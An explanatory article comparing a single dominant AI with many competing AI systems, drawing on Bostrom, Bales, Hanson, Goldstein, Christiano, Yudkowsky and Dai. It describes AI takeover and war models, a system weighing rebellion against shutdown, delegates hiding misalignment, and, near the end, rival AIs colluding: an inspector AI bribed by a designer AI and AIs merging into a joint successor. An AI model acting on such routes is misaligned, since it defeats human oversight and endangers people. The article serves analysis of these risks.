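# Many AI Systems Competing for Trust and Resources, Compared with One Dominant System

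## What it would mean for AI systems to be political actors

Writers on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have mostly pictured one of two political futures. In one, a single system, or whoever commands it, gets so far ahead that nobody can restrain it. In the other, many systems hold power at once and compete for money, allies and public trust, much as firms, parties and states do now. People could lose control of their future in either case, but it would happen in different ways and they would need different protections.

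The usual name for the one-ruler picture, "singleton", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005). The many-system picture is called "multipolar". Both pictures assume that an AI system can be a political actor, which is less obvious than it sounds.

### Tools, delegates and systems with aims of their own

A political actor is a person, institution or system whose own choices affect who governs, who gets resources or which rules apply. Voters and central banks are political actors. Elections depend on ballot boxes, but a ballot box makes no choices, so it is not a political actor.

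Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that some AI systems are already actors, unlike the ballot box. By their test, an entity functions as an actor, whether or not it is conscious, when others have to arrange their behaviour around it, respond to its outputs as decisions, and cannot easily avoid it. They point out that corporations and states became actors in much this way, because other people were already bargaining with them and regulating them. Their AI examples include a fraud-detection system that flags an account, leading the bank to freeze it, and a screening program that a hiring manager relies on to decide which applicants advance. A market fails the test because it only adds up what its participants do and has no centre that makes decisions.

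The test identifies a real form of influence, but it is broad enough to include systems that someone else controls. A bank's fraud filter affects what happens to customers, and they can't avoid it. But the bank chose the filter, sets its threshold and can switch it off, so the bank holds the power over them. This distinction matters when asking who controls the future, because the answer depends on whose choices the systems carry out.

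A tool, such as a fraud filter or a navigation app, performs a function that somebody else has fixed. A delegate acts for an identifiable person or organisation that can instruct and replace it, but it works out many of the steps itself. OpenAI's Dots, personal agents that the company unveiled in September 2026, are a consumer example. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser. A Dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps, keeps working after its user has left, and asks for approval before taking sensitive actions.

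A system may also pursue aims of its own, meaning that it selects actions because they promote a goal that no owner set or can still revise. The clearest examples are hypothetical. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) works out who would own the output of a fictional "Orphan AI" that has broken away from the company behind it.

Some philosophers doubt that a machine could fit this description. On their view, a system must "give a damn" to have goals, and that takes a body and a place in a social world. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Adam Bales (2024) thinks the objection should shift people's views but does not settle the matter. Developers might one day build systems that give a damn, and a less demanding kind of goal-directedness may be enough to cause the trouble people worry about.

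A system can also move from one case to another unannounced. Much depends on alignment, the degree to which the system's aims and conduct fit what the people it should serve want. A delegate that hides a poor fit is already pursuing its own aims in practice, even if its contract still calls it a delegate. An owner can also gradually lose the power to replace a delegate. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe how organisations redesign their procedures around a system's outputs, train staff to work with it and buy other software that depends on it. A firm that would have to close for a month to replace its AI purchasing agent still has the right to replace it, but little practical ability to do so.

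### How a system gains trust and resources

Trust here means the willingness of people or other AI systems to rely on a system or give it authority, whether or not the system deserves it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues observe that people often treat AI outputs as reliable even when they are incomplete or invented. This reliance gives the system power even when it is misplaced.

Most of the ways AI systems can gain trust are ordinary. A user gives an assistant access to her inbox after it has handled a few bookings. *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) notes that both assistants can access emails, logins and calendars. A voter asks a chatbot what a ballot measure would do and votes based on its summary. An official approves the benefit claims that software recommends because checking each one would take all day. A shop's purchasing agent accepts a delivery date from a supplier's agent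 because the last twenty deliveries came on the promised dates.

Resources are whatever helps an actor reach its aims, such as money, computing power, energy, property, data, and public office. A household gives a shopping agent a monthly budget. A developer with several agents moves servers to the one customers use most. A city might let an AI system decide parking appeals, which would give it a minor public office.

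AI systems can use trust to gain resources and resources to gain trust. If two assistants compete for the same family, the family will pay for the one it trusts. Subscription fees from a million such families fund more computing power, which improves the assistant's answers and attracts more families. Money can also buy trust more directly, through a free version or an advertising campaign. An official position is valuable even without trust, because people who need a permit adapt to whoever grants permits.

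The exchange can also involve law. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a hypothetical start-up staffed by AI agents, in which a product agent negotiates a licence for someone else's intellectual property and a market-research agent sues a data seller that failed to deliver. Agents that can make contracts and sue get the use of property and the backing of courts. If an agent is a delegate, these gains go to its owner and make the owner stronger.

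### One ruler, a few rivals or a crowd

Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own supremacy, and can effectively control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a moral code that everybody enforced on everybody else. Like a liberal state, it could contain many independent agents with their own goals. If it were a superintelligent machine, the people living under it might hardly notice it from day to day.

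Most worries about AI concern a narrower case, a single dominant agent that no rival or coalition can check. An agent would usually become dominant by gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it take control against all opposition. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that this advantage is relative, so a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that ruling can be much harder than destroying, since an actor might be able to wreck civilisation without being able to govern it or survive the retaliation. A state could also gain the advantage through superintelligence and turn international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy", in the words of *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

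A multipolar world is one in which several actors hold comparable power and none has a decisive strategic advantage. In *Multipolar Scenarios*, Raemon and Dakara define the term more loosely as any scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. Under either definition, the arrangement could be temporary. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that civilisation will eventually become a singleton, partly because human organisation has grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and beyond. He is extrapolating from that trend and treats the question as open.

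The word also covers two situations that would be quite different to live in. With four or five strong systems, politics would look familiar. Each system could watch the others and make deals with particular ones. Some might form a coalition, openly or secretly, pooling their power for a shared goal. Cooperation between AI systems against the interests of the people they serve or of the public would be collusion. Other deals would fail even though both sides would benefit, because one side could not credibly promise to keep the agreement later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

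When there are hundreds of millions of AI systems, they can no longer bargain as individually identified parties. Populations that large are plausible because AIs that can copy themselves could come to far outnumber people, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out. In a population of that size, traits that help systems compete will spread whether or not anyone wants them, and this selection pressure may shape events more than any one system's plan does. Harm can also build up without any single system being responsible for it. Bales compares a large population of modest systems, each taking a small share of resources, to locusts stripping a field.

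However, Bales notes that it is unclear how to tell one AI system from another, and therefore how to count them. Ten million copies of one model, all open to the same overnight update from their developer, might act as a single bloc in a crisis. A world with many millions of copies could therefore have only a few political actors, or one.

### Power to act and power over people

Bales shows that AI systems gaining power does not by itself imply that people lose it, because "power" has two meanings.

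Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things, while power-over is roughly the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do. Power-over need not harm anyone. A basketball coach who sets the training and picks the positions, with the team's consent and for the team's good, has power over the players but does not disempower them. Power-over disempowers people when it is illegitimate, for instance because its holder can ignore their interests.

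From these ideas Bales draws three forms of human disempowerment:

- Domination: others hold illegitimate power over people.
- Incapacitation: people lose the ability to build good lives for themselves, which includes getting food and shelter and forming relationships.
- Disenfranchisement: humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation.

Disenfranchisement and incapacitation don't always occur together. In one of Bales's scenarios, people keep most of the Earth and live well on it, while AI systems use the rest of the galaxy to build a civilisation in which humans have no say. Humanity would be disenfranchised on an enormous scale, with little or no incapacitation. A human dictator with an obedient AI army is nearly the reverse case. Most people would live under domination, but humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because a human would still choose where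 civilisation goes.

Domination can also be latent or active. If AI systems ran the armies and the economy and could safely disregard human interests, people would plausibly live under domination even if no system ever gave an order. Bales mentions that people might escape this if AI systems built institutions that limited their members' power over people, which could happen if some systems cared about human welfare and others did not.

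With the terms apart, the tempting argument looks like this:

1. Whenever one party gains power, another party loses it.
2. AI systems will gain power.
3. So people will lose power.

Line 1 is true of domination, which requires a victim, but false of power-to. A researcher who cures cancer grows rich and can do more than before, and so can the patients. Line 2 is about power-to, because it rests on the instrumental convergence thesis that systems with very different goals would tend to seek money, technology and similar resources, since these help with almost any goal. The argument therefore reaches its conclusion only by using "power" in two different senses.

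Bales sees two ways to repair it. In the first, AI systems that have power-to might use it to gain power over people, either to direct human labour or to stop people from switching them off or building a competitor. This route needs capabilities within a range he calls the Goldilocks zone. Weak systems could not control people, while very strong ones would gain little from human labour, and human anger would pose little threat to them. The route also works most simply if force serves the systems better than trade, which is far from certain.

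The other repair does not depend on a system controlling anyone. Some resources are scarce, and a system that takes them leaves less for people. Using power can have the same effect, because whoever remakes the physical world changes the conditions everyone else lives in.

In both cases the danger depends heavily on how broad a system's goals are. A trading system that only has to advise on one stock within the next minute has no use for vast resources. One built to make money, with no limit on when, how or how much, can always use more. But narrow goals are less reassuring when there are many systems, because their small claims can add up to what a single system with boundless goals would have taken. Bales raises this possibility but sets it aside as needing a separate paper. Apart from that, he finds the case for radical disempowerment fairly strong if one assumes very capable systems with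 boundless goals, but considers the existing arguments for that assumption speculative.

### How one dominant system differs from many

An old objection to a single ruler is that everything depends on it. Bostrom writes that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. By contrast, when one state among many adopts a ruinous system, rivals overtake it or intervene, some of its people leave, foreign inventions gradually reach it, and better-run neighbours give reformers an example to cite.

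But he also describes problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve. Arms races are the clearest example. Another is evolution that leads to a terrible outcome because nobody could change what it selected for. The table applies these points to AI systems.

| | One dominant system | Many competing systems |
|---|---|---|
| What has to go wrong for people to lose control? | One thing: the aims of the system, or of whoever commands it, turn out bad | Several systems fail people in the same way, or collude, or competition rewards harmful conduct that none of them planned |
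| Can anyone correct mistakes? | Only the system itself, or people it still obeys | Rivals can correct one system's mistakes; a mistake they all share, or a race between them, needs an agreement |
| Who can resist? | Nobody from outside; people inside only as far as its own rules allow | People, states and other AI systems, while they still have something to bargain with |
| What is trust worth to the system? | A great deal on the way up, little once it is secure | A lasting asset, provided people can judge the systems and switch between them |

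The left-hand column is simpler to describe, but that should not count for or against it. A good singleton would need only one thing to go right. The right-hand column has more safeguards, but nearly every one works only under certain conditions.

### Where things stand in late 2026

OpenAI competes with Meta and SpaceX in personal agents, according to The Information's *OpenAI Develops Features to Counter Grok Bot, Mulls Response to Meta’s Muse*. On 2 December, OpenAI opened its Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). These agents can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. Although they can spend real money, they are delegates because they spend it on behalf of someone who can dismiss them.

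AI agents have no legal standing of their own. Corporations have legal personhood, the ability to bear rights and duties, as the Effective Altruism Forum post *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* explains. They can therefore own property, sign contracts and answer for harms, though they cannot vote. An AI agent needs a legal entity to sponsor it before it can use ordinary financial services or enter a binding agreement, according to *The Agent Economy* (2026), and even a shell company leaves it dependent on human directors or beneficiaries. Similarly, the fictional Orphan AI in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* could not found a corporation without legal persons to oversee the management, and a company with no members at all would have an uncertain future after a 90-day grace period.

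Several US states have passed or proposed laws to keep AI systems from becoming legal persons. In 2022, Idaho became the first state to rule out AI personhood by statute. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) traces the law to a legislator's worries about orangutans with rights and trees that own themselves. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Sources disagree about Tennessee's bill. The Regulatory Review listed it as pending in June 2026, while *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts it as passed. A Kentucky representative was introducing a similar bill in September, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026). The European Union has withdrawn its own proposal for "electronic personhood", according to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026).

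Some legal scholars favour the opposite approach. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes the "A-corp", an entity that could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Courts currently trace harm by an AI agent to its principal, the person or organisation behind it, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats the question of how the law should handle an agent that has outlived its principal, or never had one, as unsettled.

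The bans are also narrower than they may seem. The Utah Code section *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, but it doesn't forbid a company from letting an AI system run its purchasing. A system can therefore direct large sums of money without owning any of it.

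## The view that competition among AI systems protects people

The most optimistic account of a world with many AI systems holds that competition would restrain them much as it restrains firms and states, even if some systems came to pursue their own aims. OpenAI and Meta, for example, have to win customers for their assistants, and a customer who dislikes one can switch to the other. On this view, a system that tried to seize power would have to defeat other systems as well as people, and it could usually achieve more of its aims by obeying the law and trading. People could side with the systems that treat them best, and they could repair or replace a bad system because no single failure would be final.

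### Law, customers and many suppliers

The economist Robin Hanson sets out much of this case in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023). He expects AI to develop under what he calls "lawful capitalism". Most innovation in history has come in small steps, so he thinks each leading system will have several rivals of similar ability. Suppliers pay damages when their systems cause harm, and their reputations suffer when the systems misbehave, so they have reason to test the systems in unusual situations and look for deception. When a system's aims turn out wrong, Hanson thinks its maker and users will usually suffer most of the harm. He compares the worst cases to military coups, or to managers who steal from a firm's owners. Where outsiders might suffer more than the people responsible, he would extend liability law and perhaps require insurance.

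He treats persuasion the same way. Teams of advertisers and game designers have outmatched individuals for decades. To the extent that people cope, they do so by listening to competing persuaders and trusting other teams to advise them on whom to believe.

This view assumes that companies and customers "roughly" choose the values their AI systems act on. One reader of LessWrong's *[Linkpost] What are reasonable AI fears?* thought the whole disagreement was about the word "roughly", because the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky denies that developers can choose a system's values even roughly with current methods. Another reader answered that ChatGPT plainly behaved more as its makers wanted than the raw model had before they trained it on human feedback. Both could be right, because customers reward the behavior they see, and a system hiding a poor fit between its values and the intended ones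 would also behave well in front of them.

Hanson's more radical claim is that values matter less than people suppose. In an older blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*, he asks readers to imagine choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to sell. They want company they like, low prices and safety from theft, and they would be unlikely to consult a survey of the residents' values. In a world run by AI systems far more capable than people, people would be in a similar position to those retirees. They could live on the income from their property, provided the systems respected it. Hanson thinks this could last if the systems kept the peace with people using the same law they used among themselves.

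The argument depends on that "if". Courts in slave societies protected slaveholders' property from other slaveholders but gave the enslaved no such protection. A commenter on the post argued that shared law protects the weak only if it includes effective ways to prevent centralised power. He thought markets had become fair only where people stopped the top elites from cheating, and that AI systems might stay honest if they were plentiful and competed with each other. On this account, shared law can protect the weak only if there is already competition.

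### Why a grab for power might not pay

Hanson accepts that AI systems could attempt what he calls a "grabby" revolution, in which a coalition takes everyone else's assets. But so could any group that believes it has a temporary majority of force. Working adults, for example, could kill retired people and take their savings. In Quillette, he argues that fear stops them more than kindness does. They fear punishment and disapproval, and they also fear that one successful grab would make a second easier to organise, and that they might be its targets. If he is right, AI systems could keep the peace without sharing human morals.

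Critics reply that conscience prevents more cheating than economists acknowledge, and that an economy full of agents who cheated whenever they could gain from it would need far more policing than the present one. Fear of becoming the next victim also weakens when the winners are so obviously different from the victims that nobody in the coalition expects to be next. The difference between software and people might be that obvious.

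Another argument is based on how power has usually been distributed. Wealth among individuals, revenue among companies and strength among nations all tend to be divided among a few large holders and many small ones. A single holder rarely has more than 80% of the total. Before considering anything specific to AI, then, one might assign a low probability to a single system taking everything.

The conclusion depends heavily on which comparison is used. In most countries one body, the state, holds nearly all the organised force. Sulla in Rome and Napoleon in 1799 took control of political systems that had many other powerful people in them. The pattern of company revenues comes from companies that courts and police prevent from using violence against each other, so it offers some evidence about AI systems under law and much less about systems strong enough to ignore it.

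Even a system that could win a war against people might prefer to trade with them. War uses up resources and might fail, while a lawful system could grow very rich. If people were too weak to threaten the system, its main reason to fight would be to take things they own, such as land or energy, and it might get those more cheaply by buying them.

### Why fighting wastes resources and still happens

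In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein analyses that choice with a model political scientists use to explain wars. Two sides, A and B, dispute a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability *p*, and the fighting destroys a share *d* of the pot whoever wins. War is therefore worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. These add up to 1 − *d*, so peace leaves an extra *d* for them to share.

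If each side is equally likely to win a war, and the war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the original total from fighting. Any split that gives each side between 0.4 and 0.6 is therefore better for both than war. The model doesn't assume goodwill, but it does assume that the two sides are roughly comparable in power. A side with an overwhelming advantage loses almost nothing by fighting, so it has little reason to bargain.

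Wars happen anyway, partly because the sides disagree about who would win. Suppose A and B are dividing a pot worth 1, and war would destroy a fifth of it. If A puts its own chance of winning at 70% and B puts A's chance at 40%, A expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from war and B expects 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. These add up to 1.04, so no split of the pot gives both sides as much as they expect from fighting. At this level of destruction, a deal becomes impossible once A's estimate of its chance exceeds B's by more than 25 percentage points.

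Goldstein expects AI systems and people to disagree widely about who would win a war between them. A score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, does not translate into odds of victory. Nobody has fought such a war before, and biological weapons may not affect software. People who think of AI as a docile tool may put their own chance of winning at 100%. Each side also has reason to bluff, and bluffs are harder to detect when neither side knows much about the other's strength.

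The other main reason is a commitment problem, which can cause war even when both sides know the odds exactly. Suppose the two sides have one pot to divide this year and another next year. The winner of a war this year gets four-fifths of the two pots combined. People have a 90% chance of winning now, but they expect AI progress to cut that chance to 10% by next year.

- If people fight now, they can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44.
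- If they keep the peace, the AI side could give them all of this year's pot. Next year it will accept no less than the 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 it could expect from fighting, which leaves people 0.28. The most they can count on is 1.28.

So people attack, even though both sides would have been better off with a binding promise of 1.5 over the two years. The AI side cannot make that promise credible, because next year it will have every reason to break it. Goldstein notes that bargaining can often absorb gradual shifts in power, so he worries more about sudden jumps in AI capability. Some concessions also shift power themselves. A working off-switch weakens an AI system in every later dispute, and permission to improve itself strengthens it, so there is little room to compromise on either.

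Once a war starts, both sides need limits they can recognise. Human armies have used coastlines and the distinction between soldiers and civilians. Goldstein doubts that an AI side would have civilians or cities that humans could spare in return for it sparing theirs, and the data centres it ran on might be in human cities.

Goldstein's remedies include better measurement of AI capabilities, limits on how fast they grow, and more trade. He also suggests that AI systems with very different designs might find it hard to act together against people, which directly supports the case for rivalry. They would be in a similar position to the mob described by the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that a man with six bullets can hold off twenty people if they cannot coordinate.

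He writes about AI on one side and humanity on the other, but the same reasoning applies to two AI systems. Five rival systems and humanity make fifteen pairs, and in any pair, one side could misjudge its odds of winning a war or fear that they will be worse next year. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a multipolar world to a single ruler, but they warn that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of long wars between superintelligent systems, a danger particular to a multipolar world. The rarer they expect such wars to be, the stronger their preference.

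### Trade, allies and the system that gains from conflict

Nations often do better by buying one another's products than by taking them, and Bales thinks an AI system might reach the same conclusion. If it attacked, people would retaliate with whatever AI systems they still controlled, and even weaker systems would narrow the gap in power. In a world with several strong AI systems, people might also ally with some of them against others. A war would also interrupt trade, which gives an AI system another reason not to attack.

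Bales cautions that trade might do most to keep peace between AI and people if there were just one advanced AI system. He infers this from a 2008 study by Martin and colleagues, in which trade between two countries lowered the risk of war between them, while trade with many partners could raise it. A country with many partners depends less on peace with any one of them. Similarly, a hundred AI systems that traded mostly with each other would lose little trade by turning against people. Evidence about states may not apply well to software, but the reasoning requires only that an AI system could find other suppliers. Peace through trade can also leave one side dominated by the other, as critics say of the Bretton Woods institutions and China's Belt and Road Initiative.

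In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (January 2026), Denis Saklakov conjectures that if any one of several advanced AI systems would lose nothing by trying to seize power, it could set off an arms race or a conflict that draws in the rest, even if most of them would prefer peace. He gives no proof and leaves the formal treatment of several systems to future work.

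He analyses one AI system facing one human authority. In his main example, the system earns 1 unit of reward per period, values each period 1% less than the one before, and faces a 1% chance per period that people will shut it down. Obedience is worth about 50 units to it. A successful takeover is worth 99, minus whatever the system loses in the fight. The system would therefore accept losing nearly 49 units to escape human control. People who know this have reason to strike first, so trust cannot last.

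But Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, and the argument for having rivals is that they could make it fail. If a failed attempt would destroy that same system, it would need about a 51% chance of success (50.25 ÷ 99) for rebellion to be worthwhile, even if fighting did it no other harm. Rivals that kept its chances below that could deter it without being benevolent. The conjecture is more convincing where one system can do terrible damage before anybody stops it, or where a system prefers conflict so strongly that it would rebel despite poor odds.

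### Twenty systems with a 10% chance each

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose, for illustration, that each new superintelligent system has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity. If one system defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of being ruled by an aligned system. If a large population of systems survives, about a tenth of them will be aligned, and the two philosophers think people would fare better with those systems as advocates than with a 10% chance of an aligned ruler.

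If there are twenty AI systems, each with an independent 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The chance that at least one is misaligned is 1 − 0.1²⁰, or virtually 100%. Whether this world looks very safe or hopeless therefore depends on how many aligned systems people need.

| Aligned systems people need, out of twenty | Chance of having that many |
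|---|---|
| 1 | 88% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 5 | 4% |
| All 20 | Practically zero |

Under these assumptions, twenty systems beat a single ruler's 10% only if people can manage with four good ones or fewer.

One good system is enough for some jobs. It can expose a flaw in a plan that all the other systems recommend, provided people listen. It can find a security hole and write a repair that everybody installs, or tip an even contest between two stronger systems by joining one side. But a single bad system can cause disaster where attack is much easier than defence and nobody can undo the damage, as with an engineered pandemic. Defenders also have to cover every field, because an attacker can choose the one with the weakest defences.

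The least realistic assumption in this calculation may be that the systems are independent. If all twenty are copies of one model, they are all aligned or all misaligned, and the chance of having at least one aligned system drops back to 10%. With four independently designed families of five copies each, the chance is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Different companies' systems could also fail together because they were trained on the same data or in similar ways. But if a single misaligned system would be fatal, people should prefer correlated systems, because twenty identical copies have a 10% chance of all being aligned, while twenty independent systems have practically none.

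### Containing failures and trying again

Supporters of a multipolar world think alignment would be a long series of attempts, rather than the single draw for each system assumed in the calculation. In their view, when the first powerful system turns out badly, developers can study what went wrong and build a better one that soon overtakes it. Alignment researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align a model like GPT-4 without having seen anything like it. A few years of trial and error on earlier models then produced methods that worked reasonably well. With a single dominant system, developers may not get another attempt after the first failure.

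More attempts could also reduce the pressure on developers to race. A developer who spends an extra six months on safety risks everything if the winner takes the world, but would only lose money if the winner takes just some market share.

Human societies have many criminals and cheats but mostly keep functioning because enough other people are willing to stop them. A population with enough aligned AI systems might police itself in the same way. Computer engineers have a more exact way to contain failures, the principle of least authority, which gives each part of a system only the access it needs for its task. The seL4 microkernel, the core of a secure operating system, follows this principle, so an attacker who breaks one component does not automatically control the others. Engineers could give the AI components of autonomous vehicles and other machines equally narrow permissions.

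Containment works only if defenders notice the failure in time, have the means to stop it, and do not have the same fault themselves. Its supporters acknowledge that the defences that keep a misaligned system from harming people would also keep an aligned system from eliminating its dangerous rivals. People would have to keep living with those rivals and paying to guard against them.

Many independent powers also have trouble agreeing to stop races that hurt them all. One answer is to give everyone an AI delegate that makes agreements easier. A delegate could constantly search for people with compatible interests, negotiate terms and watch for breaches, work that now takes lawyers and a lot of time. If two delegates could read each other's code, each could check in advance whether the other would honor an agreement. This might remove some commitment problems without a ruler to enforce it,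 as long as the delegates stayed loyal to the people they represented.

### When a small share of power is enough

Alliances can make a weak party important. Suppose it takes 51 of 100 units of power to win a contest. Two AI systems hold 48 units each, and people hold the remaining 4. Neither system can win alone, but any two of the three parties can win together, so people with 4 units are as useful to an ally as a system with 48.

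The Shapley–Shubik index measures each party's power in forming a coalition. For each order in which the parties could join, the pivotal party is the one whose arrival brings the total to at least 51. A party's index is the share of orders in which it is pivotal. Three parties can join in six orders. With holdings of 48, 48 and 4, whichever party joins second is always pivotal. Each party comes second in two of the six orders, so each has an index of one third.

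| Holdings | Index of the largest system | Index of the other system | Index of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48, 48, 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 50, 46, 4 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 52, 44, 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, two units have moved from one system to the other. People still hold 4, but their index has halved. They can no longer win with the smaller system, because their combined total is only 50 (46 + 4). They can still join it to block the leader, which also has only 50, as long as neither defects. When the leader gains two more units, it can win alone, and people's 4 units give them no power.

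The result favours the protective view more than one might expect, since small parties often hold the balance of power in parliaments. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a similar comparison with small states, which gain influence by joining coalitions. But people matter in this example only because the two large systems are nearly tied, and people may have no way to keep them so. The index also gives equal weight to every order in which members could join a coalition. If the two large systems found it easier to deal with each other than with people, they would form a coalition with 96 units and leave people out.

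### Copying a rival's strategy

People would be safer if they could keep their share of power without relying on AI systems being evenly matched. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano considers a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and people control 99%. Following an argument by Jessica Taylor, he imagines dividing people into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI. If every group can acquire influence as effectively as the AI can, then by symmetry each of the hundred parties should expect to end up with 1% of the influence over the future, and people together should expect 99%.

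The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof in game theory. In games where an extra move can never hurt, the second player cannot have a winning strategy. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then follow it too, and both would win, which is impossible. Christiano's version supposes that people with aligned AI can copy whatever plan the unaligned AI would use. Their one handicap is that they have not yet settled what they want from the distant future, so they must pursue flexible influence, such as wealth and knowledge that they can put to any use later. The assumption is that a good plan for reaching one fixed goal can also be a good plan for gaining flexible influence.

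"Expect" here means the average over possible outcomes. A lottery that gave the whole future to one of the hundred parties at random would also give people 99% on average, but at least 98 of the 99 human groups would get nothing.

Christiano's most important condition is that developers solve alignment. If they can't, an unaligned AI can do its thinking with capable systems that people can't safely use, so people can't copy its advantage. He discusses ten other ways the assumption could fail. For example, an unaligned AI could threaten to kill people, while people might have no equally frightening threat to make against software that keeps copies of itself. Critics add that an AI that defers to its users also defers to their mistakes, and that users might veto a subtle plan because they don't understand it, while an unaligned AI has no users to satisfy.

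Patience may be just as hard to copy. In Quillette, Hanson concedes that AI systems could lawfully gain wealth relative to people if they were more patient, more productive or better protected from theft. They might also keep for themselves some of the wealth they manage, as human managers do when distant owners can't monitor them. For example, if an AI system starts with 1% of all wealth and grows it by 10% a year, while people spend part of their returns and grow theirs by 5%, the system will own more than half within a century, without any crime or war. Hanson thinks people could still live comfortably but might no longer be at the centre of running civilisation, which in Bales's terms would be disenfranchisement without incapacitation.

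## The view that rival AI systems would combine against people

Competition between AI systems protects people only while the systems disagree about how to treat them. Two systems could compete fiercely for land and electricity and still agree that people should have less of both. Twenty such systems would then treat people much as a single dominant system would.

### Twenty systems and one outsider

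Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this argument in two short entries of *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals, plus humanity. He thinks the natural equilibrium is for the twenty to cooperate with each other and leave humanity out, because their agreements would depend on reasoning about each other's code, which people can't do reliably. (An equilibrium is an arrangement in which no party can do better by changing only its own conduct.)

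Yudkowsky concludes that using one AI to check another will eventually stop working. Suppose a developer has one system design microscopic machines and another inspect the designs. Unknown to the developer, the designer wants to fill the universe with staples and the inspector wants to fill it with paperclips. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any inspector that approves its designs. An inspector that could verify this commitment would have good reason to approve them. Yudkowsky also offers a cruder version, in which the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence in its blueprint. Unlike people, the inspector can see that this new system would divide everything between the designer and the inspector.

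A more speculative version of the argument is that AI systems could coordinate without communicating. Good reasoners who face the same problem tend to reach the same answer, so each system could predict the others from its own reasoning, as two accomplices who know each other well might give the police the same alibi without rehearsing it. That is a lot to expect of systems that different companies built in different ways, and most of the case that rival systems would combine doesn't depend on it.

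Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) rejects the hope that a balance of power among AI systems would protect people, because what matters is how the total number and resources of AI systems compare with those of people. On the estimates he uses, whoever trained the first system with human-level skills could run several hundred million copies for about a year on the same computing power. That is roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. But Karnofsky assumes that the systems have different goals from people and are willing to act together, which is the point in dispute.

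In theory, if humanity and twenty AI systems all want different things, an alliance of humanity and nine AI systems should be as likely as any other alliance of ten. Yudkowsky is right only if something makes two AI systems with opposed goals better partners for each other than either would be for people. He suggests this is the ability to make promises that the other side can check.

### A die roll in place of a war

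Human states mostly lack that ability, and they lose a great deal as a result. The computer engineer Wei Dai gives an example in the discussion of his post *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019). Countries A and B both know that A would have a 90% chance of conquering B in a war that would cost each of them $1 trillion. Since they agree on the odds, they could roll a ten-sided die instead of fighting. B would surrender on nine of the faces, A would leave B alone on the tenth, and each side would save $1 trillion either way.

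But if A loses the roll, nothing stops it from attacking anyway, and it would still win with probability 0.9. If B agrees to the roll, its chance of being conquered is therefore 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.99. B does better to fight at once, which gives it a 10% chance of staying free instead of 1%.

Buying B out fails for the same reason. B could surrender peacefully in return for a payment that reflects its one-in-ten chance, but A can take the payment back once it rules B. This is the commitment problem from Goldstein's account of war, but here it arises without any expected shift in power.

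### Building a joint successor

Dai thinks AI systems might be able to escape this trap by merging, an idea he had set out in *trade or merge?* (2008), a message to a mailing list. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. Trading involves haggling, enforcing contracts and missing good deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these costs but adds another, because managers and staff may pursue their own interests at the company's expense. AI systems could avoid that cost too if they merged in roughly this way:

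1. Each system expresses what it wants as a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a score.
2. The two systems bargain over how much weight each function will get.
3. They build a third AI that aims for the highest weighted average of the two scores. Each of them checks, during construction, that the new AI will really pursue this aim.
4. They transfer all their information and property to the new AI.

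Dai thinks the checking this plan requires is much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running, because the two systems only have to inspect something they are building together.

Either system could still cheat by keeping its property after the other has given up its own. The builders can remove that temptation by instructing the successor to carry out the joint plan only once both have transferred their property. If only one has, the successor acts exactly as that system would have, so neither loses anything by going first.

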